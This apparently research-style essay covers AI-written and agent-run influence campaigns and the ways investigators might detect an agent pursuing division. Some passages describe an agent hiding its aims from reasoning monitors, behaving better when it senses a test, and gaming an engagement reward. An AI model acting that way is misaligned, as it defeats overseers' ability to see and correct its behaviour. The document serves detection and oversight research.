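In 2018 Twitter published a large archive of the agency's tweets. A language model trained on such an archive could learn to write convincing characters on both sides of a dispute, to mix political posts with harmless ones and to respond quickly to the news. It would also learn the agency's mistakes unless someone filtered them out. For example, about a quarter of the agency's Facebook and Instagram advertisements never reached anyone.

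If someone instructed the model to imitate the agency, any division it caused would result from that instruction, and the model wouldn't need to know whether the method worked. Learning what works is much harder, because the archive contains the agency's posts and people's reactions to them, but not what those people believed before and after reading them. Training on the archive therefore could not teach a model which posts had divided anyone.

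Even learning which posts were popular would be difficult for the model. A post from an account with 300,000 followers will usually get more likes than the same post from a new account, and the agency's accounts often promoted each other. A model that was given only the text might learn to associate certain wording with popularity that had other causes. It might also learn to be less hostile than its operators expected. The agency's most followed Instagram account focused on Black culture and drew more than 28 million reactions, and others in its top ten celebrated veterans or supported small businesses. A model rewarded for engagement might learn to make people feel proud of their own group, and turn to outrage only if that brought in more reactions.

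Models also learn from what people have written about the agency, much of it on the assumption that the campaign worked. A model asked for an effective way to divide a country might recommend the agency's methods because they are famous. Claims by the agency's own staff could mislead the model in the same way. One employee described opening a bottle of champagne when Trump won and called his victory the most important result of their work. But the measurements the agency's managers are known to have used, such as likes, comments, reposts and audience size, couldn't show whether the agency had contributed to his victory.

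## Influence campaigns written or run by AI

The Internet Research Agency paid people to write for both sides of American disputes. The operators of Uncle Spam, the Chinese campaign about tariffs, used ChatGPT instead. They often asked it to write for both sides in the same session, which fits OpenAI's view that they were exploiting existing divisions.

The shared sessions make it unlikely that two groups with opposite opinions were using the same accounts, but they don't show which of the three explanations for posting on both sides is right. Some of the operators' other requests fit audience-building better. The operators asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists, help analysing people's characteristics and affiliations, and advice on when to post to get the most engagement. When Meta first described the group in 2022, its staff had been posting during Chinese office hours,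 when most Americans were asleep.

The people they invented were also unevenly split, and many were American veterans who criticised the Trump administration. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts took each side, so the campaign may have leaned against the government overall.

Most of the campaign's posts on X got few or no likes or reposts. Some accounts had thousands of followers, but those followers rarely reacted and may have been fake. OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

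### Two sides with one message

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another Chinese operation, Sneer Review, that used ChatGPT to write comments both praising and criticising the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Some of the praise also criticised American tariffs, arguing that they had caused economic hardship that forced the United States to close the agency. Someone who only counted comments for and against the closure would find both sides and could miss the criticism of tariffs.

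On subjects closer to China's interests, the operators took only one side. They attacked a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party and a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment. The contrast with their even-handedness about an American dispute suggests they didn't much mind what Americans thought about foreign aid, though they may also have found the closure of an American agency a convenient way to attract attention.

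ChatGPT also wrote the replies. One account would post a comment and others would answer it, which made the discussion look real. OpenAI found 220 generated comments for a TikTok video about the activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so the campaign had probably written most of what a visitor saw. The operators also had ChatGPT draft a performance review, with timelines, platforms and account maintenance tasks. Like the Internet Research Agency's quotas, these measure the work done rather than its effect on opinions.

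A campaign can also try to divide a country while taking only one side. An operation with likely links to Iran, known as STORM-2035, used ChatGPT to write posts in favour of Scottish independence and Irish reunification, and published them from accounts that posed as local residents. Someone who wants to break up a rival country has no reason to argue for keeping it together. But the operators also praised Iran's military, and they may simply have supported whatever embarrassed a Western government. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

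### Campaigns with a clear direction

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that each argued one side. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. They specified that their cartoons could show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

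These instructions leave little doubt that people chose the direction. People also seem to have been the ones who learned what worked. The data centre group's reports describe repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, so the group could drop what failed and ask for more of what succeeded. ChatGPT edited some of these reports, but editing them doesn't reward the model for the results they describe.

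When the data centre group asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. Apart from the wording of the posts, this refusal is the clearest choice the AI made in either campaign, and it limited what the operators could do.

Neither campaign got much engagement from real people. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see the campaigns, because the data centre campaign criticised the industry OpenAI depends on, and accounts connected to the tariff campaign spread false claims that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Chinese accounts repeated complaints about electricity prices, but this is no evidence that they caused them. Many Americans worry about those prices for their own reasons, and OpenAI accepts that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

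### AI that posts as well as writes

By mid-2026 some operators were using AI to publish as well as to write. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) says every covert influence network it describes used generative AI. Some used it only for profile pictures, while others automated the production of text, images and video.

Most of these networks took identifiable political positions. One Iranian network, whose Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers, posed as American activists and students and posted anti-Republican content. A Russian network, which included people whom investigators had earlier suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, supported the governments of Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates and criticised those of Moldova and Ukraine. Another Russian network ran a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published an invented index of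 countries' sovereignty to argue that some were losing theirs to the United States, NATO and the European Union. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted it, according to the company's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In its nine case studies, Meta doesn't describe any network as arguing both sides of the same dispute.

A commercial network in Israel automated more of its work than most such networks. It ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network used AI to write comments that suited each post, and clusters of fake accounts posted them to make its main accounts look popular. It published anti-Muslim material in France, Britain and Australia, attacks on the governments of Iran and Angola, and partisan content in Togo and Gabon.

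Meta thinks the network was a business with several clients who wanted different things, though all of this together might look like an attempt to spread discord everywhere. A business like this could also work for two political rivals in the same country. Neither the business nor its AI would then have a stake in division itself, except that the business might earn more if the rivals kept fighting.

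Meta also found that ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, promoted the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans and surveyed them on whether they viewed him positively. Without a comparison group, a survey like this can't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind, but for an operator promoting a particular view, it is a much better measure of success than likes. An operator trying to increase division would need to ask how each side felt about the other, and Meta mentions no such survey.

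Meta called the growing automation technically significant but had not yet seen operators make extensive use of agents that plan, act and adapt to feedback on their own.

### Accounts run by agents

A month later, The New York Times reported that operators in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. The Jerusalem Post summarised the investigation in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The operators had downloaded and modified Chinese open models. Their agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and posted about politics. American officials told the Times that this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating messages.

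American intelligence agencies and security experts traced the accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. According to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* ("The New Bot Army", 2026), the Iranian network posed as American citizens.

One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware company NSO Group had founded in Tel Aviv. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts that discussed the coming Israeli elections. Its agents, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

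IntelEye confirms it used DeepSeek but denies trying to influence anyone. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told The New York Times that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns". He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said it was meant to improve detection. He also said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success.

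The posts on both sides are consistent with this explanation. A company testing a model might want to know whether it would argue for either side, and posting for both would avoid helping one candidate. But voters who read the comments could not have known they were part of a test. The company could support its account by publishing the agents' instructions and what it learned about detection.

Those instructions would also show whether the company asked the agents to post on both sides. If it didn't, the agents may have done so without any plan, by agreeing with whatever post they were commenting on. Williams and colleagues found that language models trained on users' approval can learn to endorse whatever opinion a user expresses. Such an agent would praise Netanyahu under a supporter's post and criticise him under an opponent's. The comments would then look like a campaign to divide people,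 even though neither the company nor the agents had aimed to do so.

### Who chose what

The public evidence about the main campaigns comes to this:

| Campaign | Who chose the goal | What the AI chose | What anyone measured | Feedback to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle Spam | Operators | Wording, images, advice on timing | Likes, reposts, followers | None reported |
| Sneer Review | Operators | Wording of comments and replies | Likes, views, tasks completed | None reported |
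| Data Center Bandwagon | Operators, probably for provincial governments | Wording and images, and refusal of personal attacks | Engagement, results of the operators' tests | None reported; the operators did the testing |
| Tech and Tariffs | Operators | Wording and images | Engagement | None reported |
| Israeli commercial network | Probably clients | Wording of comments | Followers | None reported |
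| Chinese and Iranian agents | State-backed groups | Details of profiles and posts, and some coordination | Nothing reported | None reported |
| IntelEye | The company | Comments, and possibly which side to take | Engagement | Unknown |

No known campaign shows an agent trying to divide people without being told to. IntelEye's campaign comes closest, but only because nobody outside the company knows what it told its agents. Even if the agents had decided on their own to take both sides, division would be an instrumental strategy only if they did so because a divided audience helped them achieve their goal.

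The absence of a known case may not mean that none exists. OpenAI could read Uncle Spam's requests, but an operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves no such record with the company that made the model. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the instructions given to the agents with the most freedom.

On the other hand, AI companies publish the cases they find most striking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among other misuse, says it presents the most notable and novel activity the company found, not typical misuse. An agent that had started promoting division on its own initiative would be very notable, so a company that discovered one would probably have written about it. The lack of such reports is some evidence that these cases are rare, at least among users of the big American models.

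Anthropic describes a working feedback loop in an espionage operation rather than an influence campaign. A Russian group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote the software and checked again until none detected it, without anyone having to work out why a version had failed or what to try next.

The loop works because the result comes back quickly and is either yes or no. An agent running a fake account can count a post's likes almost as quickly, but it can't see whether readers now dislike their opponents more. Anyone who builds a similar loop for influence will therefore probably reward engagement, and any lasting division will be a by-product.

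Agents rewarded for the number of comments could also cheat, and score very well, by arguing with each other. Most of the comments on Sneer Review's video probably came from the campaign itself. The agents might even take both sides to keep the argument going, which would look like a strategy of division but wouldn't need a human audience.

### The forecast of AI swarms

Some researchers expect campaigns to develop into "swarms", large groups of AI agents that maintain separate identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. A swarm could try thousands of approaches at once and copy the ones that worked, using feedback that the known campaigns seem to lack. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that campaigns led by agents will probably become more common, and that agents can look more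 like human users.

The simplest reason to take the forecast seriously is that many unpopular posts can together get a lot of views. If 1,000 accounts each published ten posts a day, and each post got as few views as STORM-2035's tweets did, the posts would get between 1.5 and 3.5 million views a day in total. But most of those views might come from the same few people, as Eady and colleagues found for tweets from Russian accounts.

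About nine tenths of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, which suggests that swarms are harder to run than this sum implies. High volume can also achieve little. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, produces many advertisements, but Meta says its automated systems typically block them before anyone sees them.

The most direct evidence against a rapid change comes from Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks Russian and Chinese accounts on X. It found that these accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, although AI had made posts cheaper to produce. Each country consistently had between about 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts. The company concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to publish more, and that they haven't widely adopted agents to create new accounts.

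This fits with Meta's assessment, and it doesn't contradict The New York Times, since a few groups can use agents before most do. But Two Six Technologies can only count accounts it has identified as fake. If agents blend in as well as Crichton expects, the company is most likely to miss the accounts they run. A fall in the number of obvious fakes might then mean that operators have given up, or that they have improved. The figures also cover only X, while the campaigns run by agents used several platforms.

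In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft the doctrine for their campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, also used Claude to produce articles. These examples show that propagandists find AI useful for their work, but not that anyone believed the results.

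People who expect swarms to succeed can point to experiments on persuasion. In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a podcast with Alan Rozenshtein and DiResta, the psychologist David Rand discusses research in which conversations with AI changed which candidate voters preferred. But volunteers in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, whereas a fake account has to get a stranger to read its comment and reply. The known campaigns mostly failed to get that far. An agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once might get that far more often than a person with a quota of comments, which is probably the best argument that swarms could do better than past campaigns.

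Even a persuasive swarm wouldn't necessarily divide people. Forecasters worry, for example, that a swarm could fake a consensus by inventing hundreds of neighbours who all seem to agree. That would push real people in one direction, and if it worked on everyone, it would reduce polarization. A swarm could instead fill both camps with extremists. Donkers and Ziegler's experiment with quarrelling agents suggests that this might make a country look more divided long before it changed anyone's opinions.

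## How a polarizing strategy could be detected

A single post seldom reveals whether its author wants to divide people. It may be true, lawful and similar to what sincere people write, as many of the Internet Research Agency's posts about veterans and Black-owned businesses were. Some of the agency's accounts barely looked political. On Reddit, it posted most often in a forum for jokes (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026, *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*). A moderation rule strict enough to catch such posts would also remove many sincere ones.

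He and colleagues make the same point about their simulated persuaders, whose individual messages looked ordinary and whose influence showed only in the overall distribution of opinion. When the researchers removed the persuaders after 30 of 50 rounds, leaving no accounts to detect, opposition to the majority view still ended 5.5 percentage points higher than it would have been without them.

Identifying AI-written text is of limited help in detecting a polarizing strategy. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the best general-purpose models caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged about one human document in 10,000. But the documents averaged 751 words, far more than a typical comment. Many honest people also now use AI to polish or translate their writing, so the fact that a machine wrote a post is weak evidence of why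 someone published it.

### Finding accounts that work together

Investigators look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested the usual detection methods by hiding invented campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East. An AI wrote the campaigns, most of which used ten channels, and the researchers knew which channels were part of a campaign.

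Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| What the method looks for | AUC against a careless campaign | AUC after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 when the AI rewords each post |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 when posts are up to six hours apart |
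| Posts with similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87 to 0.94 when each channel makes its point once a day, not four times |

The AUC of 0.87 in the bottom row means that about 25 of the 195 ordinary channels rank above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the quiet campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the analyst would also have had to flag about 17% of the ordinary ones, including 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a platform that acted on such a list to protect a debate could easily silence one side of it.

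The method may also become less accurate as more people write with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, the ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real channels do, and no method could pick out the campaign. Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's claims, and the detector then wrongly flagged several of them as part of the campaign.

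Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, ask when a group is detectable at all. For each pair of accounts they calculate *p*, the probability that two independent accounts would act as close together in time as these two did. On average −ln *p* is 1 for independent pairs and 1 + μ for coordinating pairs, so μ measures how strongly the accounts coordinate. When *k* accounts hide among *n*, and *k* is small, no method can find them reliably unless μ is above roughly

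√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

This matters when one operator works on both sides. The network that Arif and colleagues mapped had 22,020 accounts, including 22 left-wing and 7 right-wing accounts run by the agency. By the formula, the threshold is about 0.7 for all 29 together, 0.8 for the 22 and 1.6 for the 7, though the formula is only approximate for groups this small. An investigator who treats the two sides as separate campaigns may therefore miss the smaller one. Combining independent kinds of activity, such as hashtags, links and replies, also lowers the threshold. Four kinds of equal strength would halve it.

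Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 known operations. They could nearly always find some group more tightly connected than chance would explain, but the group often wasn't the operation. Fans, activists and newsrooms also act together, so finding a cluster is poor evidence that someone is running it.

### Linking accounts that disagree

Methods that look for similar messages are badly suited to detecting an operator whose personas argue opposing sides. Antonakaki and Ioannidis gave all the channels in each campaign the same message, so their results don't show how well the methods would link opposed personas.

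Working hours may link accounts run by the same operator better than the content of their posts does. Tian and Rizoiu used only the times of accounts' posts and whether each was an original post, a reply or a repost. They trained a model on state-run Twitter accounts, then applied it to the Internet Research Agency's Reddit accounts without training it on any examples from Reddit. It scored an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94. Models that read the posts scored at most 0.81 when moved from Twitter to Reddit in the same way, because the agency wrote differently for each audience. Its staff kept Moscow office hours on both platforms, and the accounts that wrote in English kept nearly the same hours as those that wrote in Russian.

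The error rates are still high for a method used to ban accounts. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, versions of the model caught between 43% and 74% of the agency's accounts. The same cutoff would have flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts, so each platform needs its own cutoff. The method also separates organised work from casual use much better than it separates one organisation from another. The ordinary Reddit users it flagged were mostly active on weekdays, like people with office jobs.

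AI agents can post at any hour, so an operator could have each one post at times that suit its supposed home town. That would remove the most useful signal in this study. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that AI personas were excessively consistent across topics, which might give them away over time instead. But it tested only eight personas writing short replies in English, and an operator who read the paper could tell the agents to be less consistent.

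Writing style can also link accounts, at least when people do the writing. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the Reddit user behind 31% of recent comments from one comment alone. This works for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training, which would not include a newly invented persona. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) matched accounts to each other instead. While keeping 99% of its matches correct, it found 45.1% of the links between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of the links between accounts that the same people used in different film forums on Reddit. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) points out that these methods can also confuse two people who write about the same topic, because they use many of the same words.

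If an AI writes for both personas, their shared style identifies only the model, which millions of other people may use. Even the model may be hard to identify if it is one of the Chinese models that some operators now run. The best detectors in Desai and colleagues' study identified the right company for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude. A serious risk of these techniques is that they can also unmask dissidents, who may have more to lose than propagandists.

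### How much posting on both sides reveals

Once an investigator knows which accounts belong to the same network, posts on both sides of a dispute may suggest that the network aims to divide people. The reliability of that inference depends on how common it is for networks to have that aim.

Imagine 1,000 coordinated networks, 50 of which aim at division. Of those 50, 80% post on both sides. So do 10% of the other 950, perhaps because they have several clients, are gathering followers for later or will publish anything popular. Nobody knows the real figures, but these give the following result:

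| | Aim at division | Have another aim | Share that aim at division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Post on both sides | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Also test positive on a second, independent test | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

A network that posts on both sides is six times as likely to be seeking division as a network picked at random, but 70% of the networks that do so have another goal. Adding a second test with the same error rates raises the share seeking division from 30% to about 77%, though it also misses more of the networks that investigators want to find, bringing the total missed to 18 of 50.

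The improvement depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the second test looks for accounts on opposite sides that reply to each other. An agency that works for two rival politicians might easily test positive on both. If half of the 95 innocent networks tested positive again, instead of a tenth, only 40% of the networks that tested positive twice would be aiming at division. More evidence of the same kind would add little, so an investigator needs evidence of why the network behaves as it does.

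### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to get such evidence without access to the operator. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, by using observed behaviour to search for a reward that would explain it.

Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts. At each step, an account is in one of three situations: someone has just reshared its post, someone has replied to it or mentioned it, or nobody has reacted. It then posts, reshares, replies or does nothing. That makes 12 combinations. For each account, the method searches for 12 rewards that would make its observed sequence of actions likely, on the assumption that accounts more often do what rewards them more. The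 version that worked best builds each reward from five weights:

reward = θ₁ × (others reshared) + θ₂ × (others replied) + θ₃ × (posts) + θ₄ × (reshares) + θ₅ × (replies)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers then trained a standard classifier to recognise trolls from the 12 rewards.

Luceri and colleagues applied their classifier to 342 troll accounts and 1,981 other users from the 2016 election. Its AUC was 0.891. It caught 79.5% of the trolls and correctly cleared 83.2% of the other users. An older method, which grouped accounts by their sequences of actions, had scattered the trolls among ordinary users. Luceri and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged about one ordinary user in six, though they call it conservative. At these rates, on a platform where one account in 1,000 was a troll, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

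Trolls seemed to find posting and resharing more rewarding than ordinary users did, and they posted whether or not anyone had reacted. Ordinary users seemed to care more about having their posts reshared. Luceri and colleagues think the trolls' behaviour fits their purpose of spreading content. It would also fit employees with a quota of comments to fill, who would keep posting regardless of reactions. The inferred reward describes a pattern of behaviour, and people with quite different motives can produce the same pattern.

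This version also could not have found a reward for division, because the audience's division was not one of the five items. Adding it might not help. Suppose every post that brings 10 more replies also raises the audience's division by 2 points. An account that values each reply at 1 and division at 0 would then behave exactly like one that values replies at 0 and each point of division at 5. No amount of observation could distinguish the two accounts until replies and division stopped rising in that fixed ratio.

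Later studies have done more to improve detection than to explain motives. Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 349,455 pro-Russian posts about the invasion of Ukraine. They found that bots mostly responded to messages supporting the invasion, while responses to messages opposing it came mainly from humans. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the method to Reddit. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, used it there to look for 99 of the Internet Research Agency's accounts among 12,064 users.

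Schneider and colleagues measured detection with macro-F1, a score that balances missed trolls against false accusations and gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight. Inverse reinforcement learning scored 93.4%, and a classifier that used the text of the posts scored 91.2%. Counting how often each account took each action in each situation scored 93.9%, so inferring a reward added nothing to detection. After only three actions, the counts scored 91.4%, against 74.2% for the text classifier, because trolls tended to begin by starting new discussions while ordinary newcomers replied to existing ones.

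Three of the agency's accounts went undetected every time. They mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, and the researchers found nothing in their posts that clearly suggested state influence. A conversational AI agent might well look like them. Nearly all of this research uses accounts that people ran a decade ago, so its error rates may poorly predict how well these methods would detect AI agents.

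### Testing the system itself

An investigator who can run the system can create situations where the most divisive post isn't the one that would get the most replies, rather than waiting for them to occur. Suppose a company's AI agent posts in online forums about a proposed rent control law and earns one point for every reply. Its posts have become hostile, some towards tenants and others towards landlords. Three tests could help the investigator find out why.

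An investigator can mirror the two sides by building a second version of the forum in which everyone who supported the law now opposes it, and the reverse. If the agent merely favours tenants, it will continue to favour them. If it doesn't care who wins, it should now treat the law's opponents as it treated supporters, and the reverse. Chen and Rácz's adversary, which was indifferent between the two extremes, would behave this way.

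Testing whether an agent favors one side can rule out a simple partisan, but it can't show that the agent's goal is division. Many harmless systems also have no preferred side, such as an agent that agrees with whoever it is talking to, or one that has learned that rude posts get replies. The test can also make a polarizing agent look partisan. For example, a language model may imitate angry tenants better than angry landlords because its training data included many more angry posts by tenants. Using an invented dispute between two invented groups would reduce this problem.

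An investigator can compare the agent with a version retrained on simulated readers who reset after every post, so that it gains nothing from changing them. This follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited user tampering, which compares a system with one trained where users never change.

Suppose the agent makes ten posts. A calm post gets 6 replies. A hostile post gets 5, but it angers the readers so that every later post gets one more reply than it otherwise would. Alternatively, suppose hostile posts get 8 replies at once and have the same later effect. The best strategies are:

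| Immediate replies to a hostile post | If readers stay angry | If readers reset after each post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a calm post gets 6) | Hostile for the first eight posts, then calm: 96 replies | Calm throughout: 60 replies |
| 8 (a calm post gets 6) | Hostile throughout | Hostile throughout |

In the top row, the agent was hostile because angrier readers would benefit it later, so it stops when that benefit is gone. In the bottom row, it continues because the immediate replies are reason enough. This agent also benefits from angrier readers, but that doesn't affect its behavior.

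If the hostility stops, the agent was trying to change its readers, though not necessarily to divide them. It may have been trying to get them to comment on everything. To find out, the investigator can run the test twice more, once holding constant only how the two sides feel about each other, and once holding constant only the readers' commenting habits. If the agent stops its hostile posts in the first run but continues them in the second, it was trying to divide its readers.

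An investigator can't reset real people, but could show each post to readers who have never seen the agent before. The agent would then gain no later replies by changing its current readers. The investigator would again have to retrain the agent under these conditions. A capable language model might also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

**Investigators can compare the agent's audience with the audience of a different system.** They randomly assign some forums to the agent and others to a calmer agent that posts equally often, then survey the members before and after. They need to assign whole forums rather than individual members because people who read the agent's posts also talk to people who don't. Of the three tests, only this one shows whether the agent harmed anyone.

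Detecting a polarizing strategy in an experiment takes a lot of people. If the agent's effect were 0.03 standard deviations, the size Stray and colleagues found when they changed people's feeds, a simple comparison would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Assigning whole forums rather than individuals would usually increase that number, and using people's earlier answers would reduce it. The result may also depend on what the researchers measure. Wang and colleagues describe a review that attributed much of the disagreement about echo chambers to differences in measurement, since some researchers measured what people saw, some whom they were connected to and others what they believed. Researchers should choose the measure in advance so that they aren't tempted to pick whichever one changed.

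A more divided audience doesn't show that the agent wanted to divide it, and an agent that tries to divide people and fails will look innocent. The tests are much more informative together:

| Why the agent posts hostile content | Behaviour mirrors? | Stops when the gain from changing readers is gone? | Readers more divided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It favours one side | No | No | Perhaps |
| Hostile posts get quick replies | Yes | No | Perhaps |
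| Angrier camps reply more later | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works |
| Habitual commenters reply more later | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Someone told it to divide people | Yes | No | Yes, if it works |

An agent told to divide people can look just like one that has learned that rudeness gets replies. An investigator who can read the agent's instructions can tell the two apart without a behavioural test. OpenAI, for example, could read the Uncle Spam operators' requests.

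### What a model writes and what happens inside it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator could read it. If the rent control agent wrote that it should turn tenants and landlords against each other so that both would keep coming back, that would be strong evidence of an instrumental strategy. A note that a post "will get people arguing" would be weaker evidence, because it also fits an agent that only wants replies today.

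Finding no mention of division in an agent's reasoning would show much less than finding one. If a company penalised its agent for writing about division, the agent might learn to leave division out of its reasoning and go on posting in the same way.

An agent's reasoning may also contain no plan to polarize people. Training favours behaviour that has earned more reward, so an agent can learn to provoke people without representing any purpose for it. Recommender systems generally don't write out any reasoning.

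Researchers can also try to interpret a model's internal activity. For the rent control agent, this might reveal a prediction of how angry its readers will be next week. They would still have to check whether that prediction affected what the agent posted, and the test with reset readers is a good way to do so.

Inverse reinforcement learning could also help. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward that a language model seems to have learned and searches it for features that correspond to cheating. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calculates a range of rewards that could explain a model's outputs. This would be useful for judging whether a model is rewarded for replies or for division, because a wide range would show that the evidence can't separate the two. However, the paper's main demonstration concerned toxic language, which appears in the text itself. Division occurs in the audience, so an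 investigator would need more than the model's outputs to detect it.

### Who can get the data

Most of these methods need data that only platforms have, and researchers have lost much of their access to it. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Telegram publishes nothing about the accounts it removes, according to Antonakaki and Ioannidis. The shortage of confirmed cases is just as limiting. Reddit named 944 suspected accounts in 2018, but Schneider and colleagues could find activity for only 147 and know of no other Reddit data that identifies individual accounts over several years.

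The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to reverse this. Its Article 40 requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. These are services with more than 45 million users in the EU, and there are about 25 of them, according to notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots.

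In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for opening its data to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The law never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use the lack of a definition to offer ready-made, anonymous totals. Totals might show that a country's users had become more hostile, but an investigator who wants to link two opposed accounts by the hours when they are active needs the time of every post.

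Even generous access to posts and timestamps would mainly help find coordinated accounts. Comparing audiences also requires surveys and someone who can assign different systems to different people. Mirroring the two sides and resetting the readers require a copy of the system that researchers can run and retrain. Companies can run these tests on their own recommenders and chatbots, and outside researchers can run them on open models. An operator who has modified an open model on private computers is unlikely to hand over a copy, so investigators would have to infer that agent's aims from its posts, which is error-prone.
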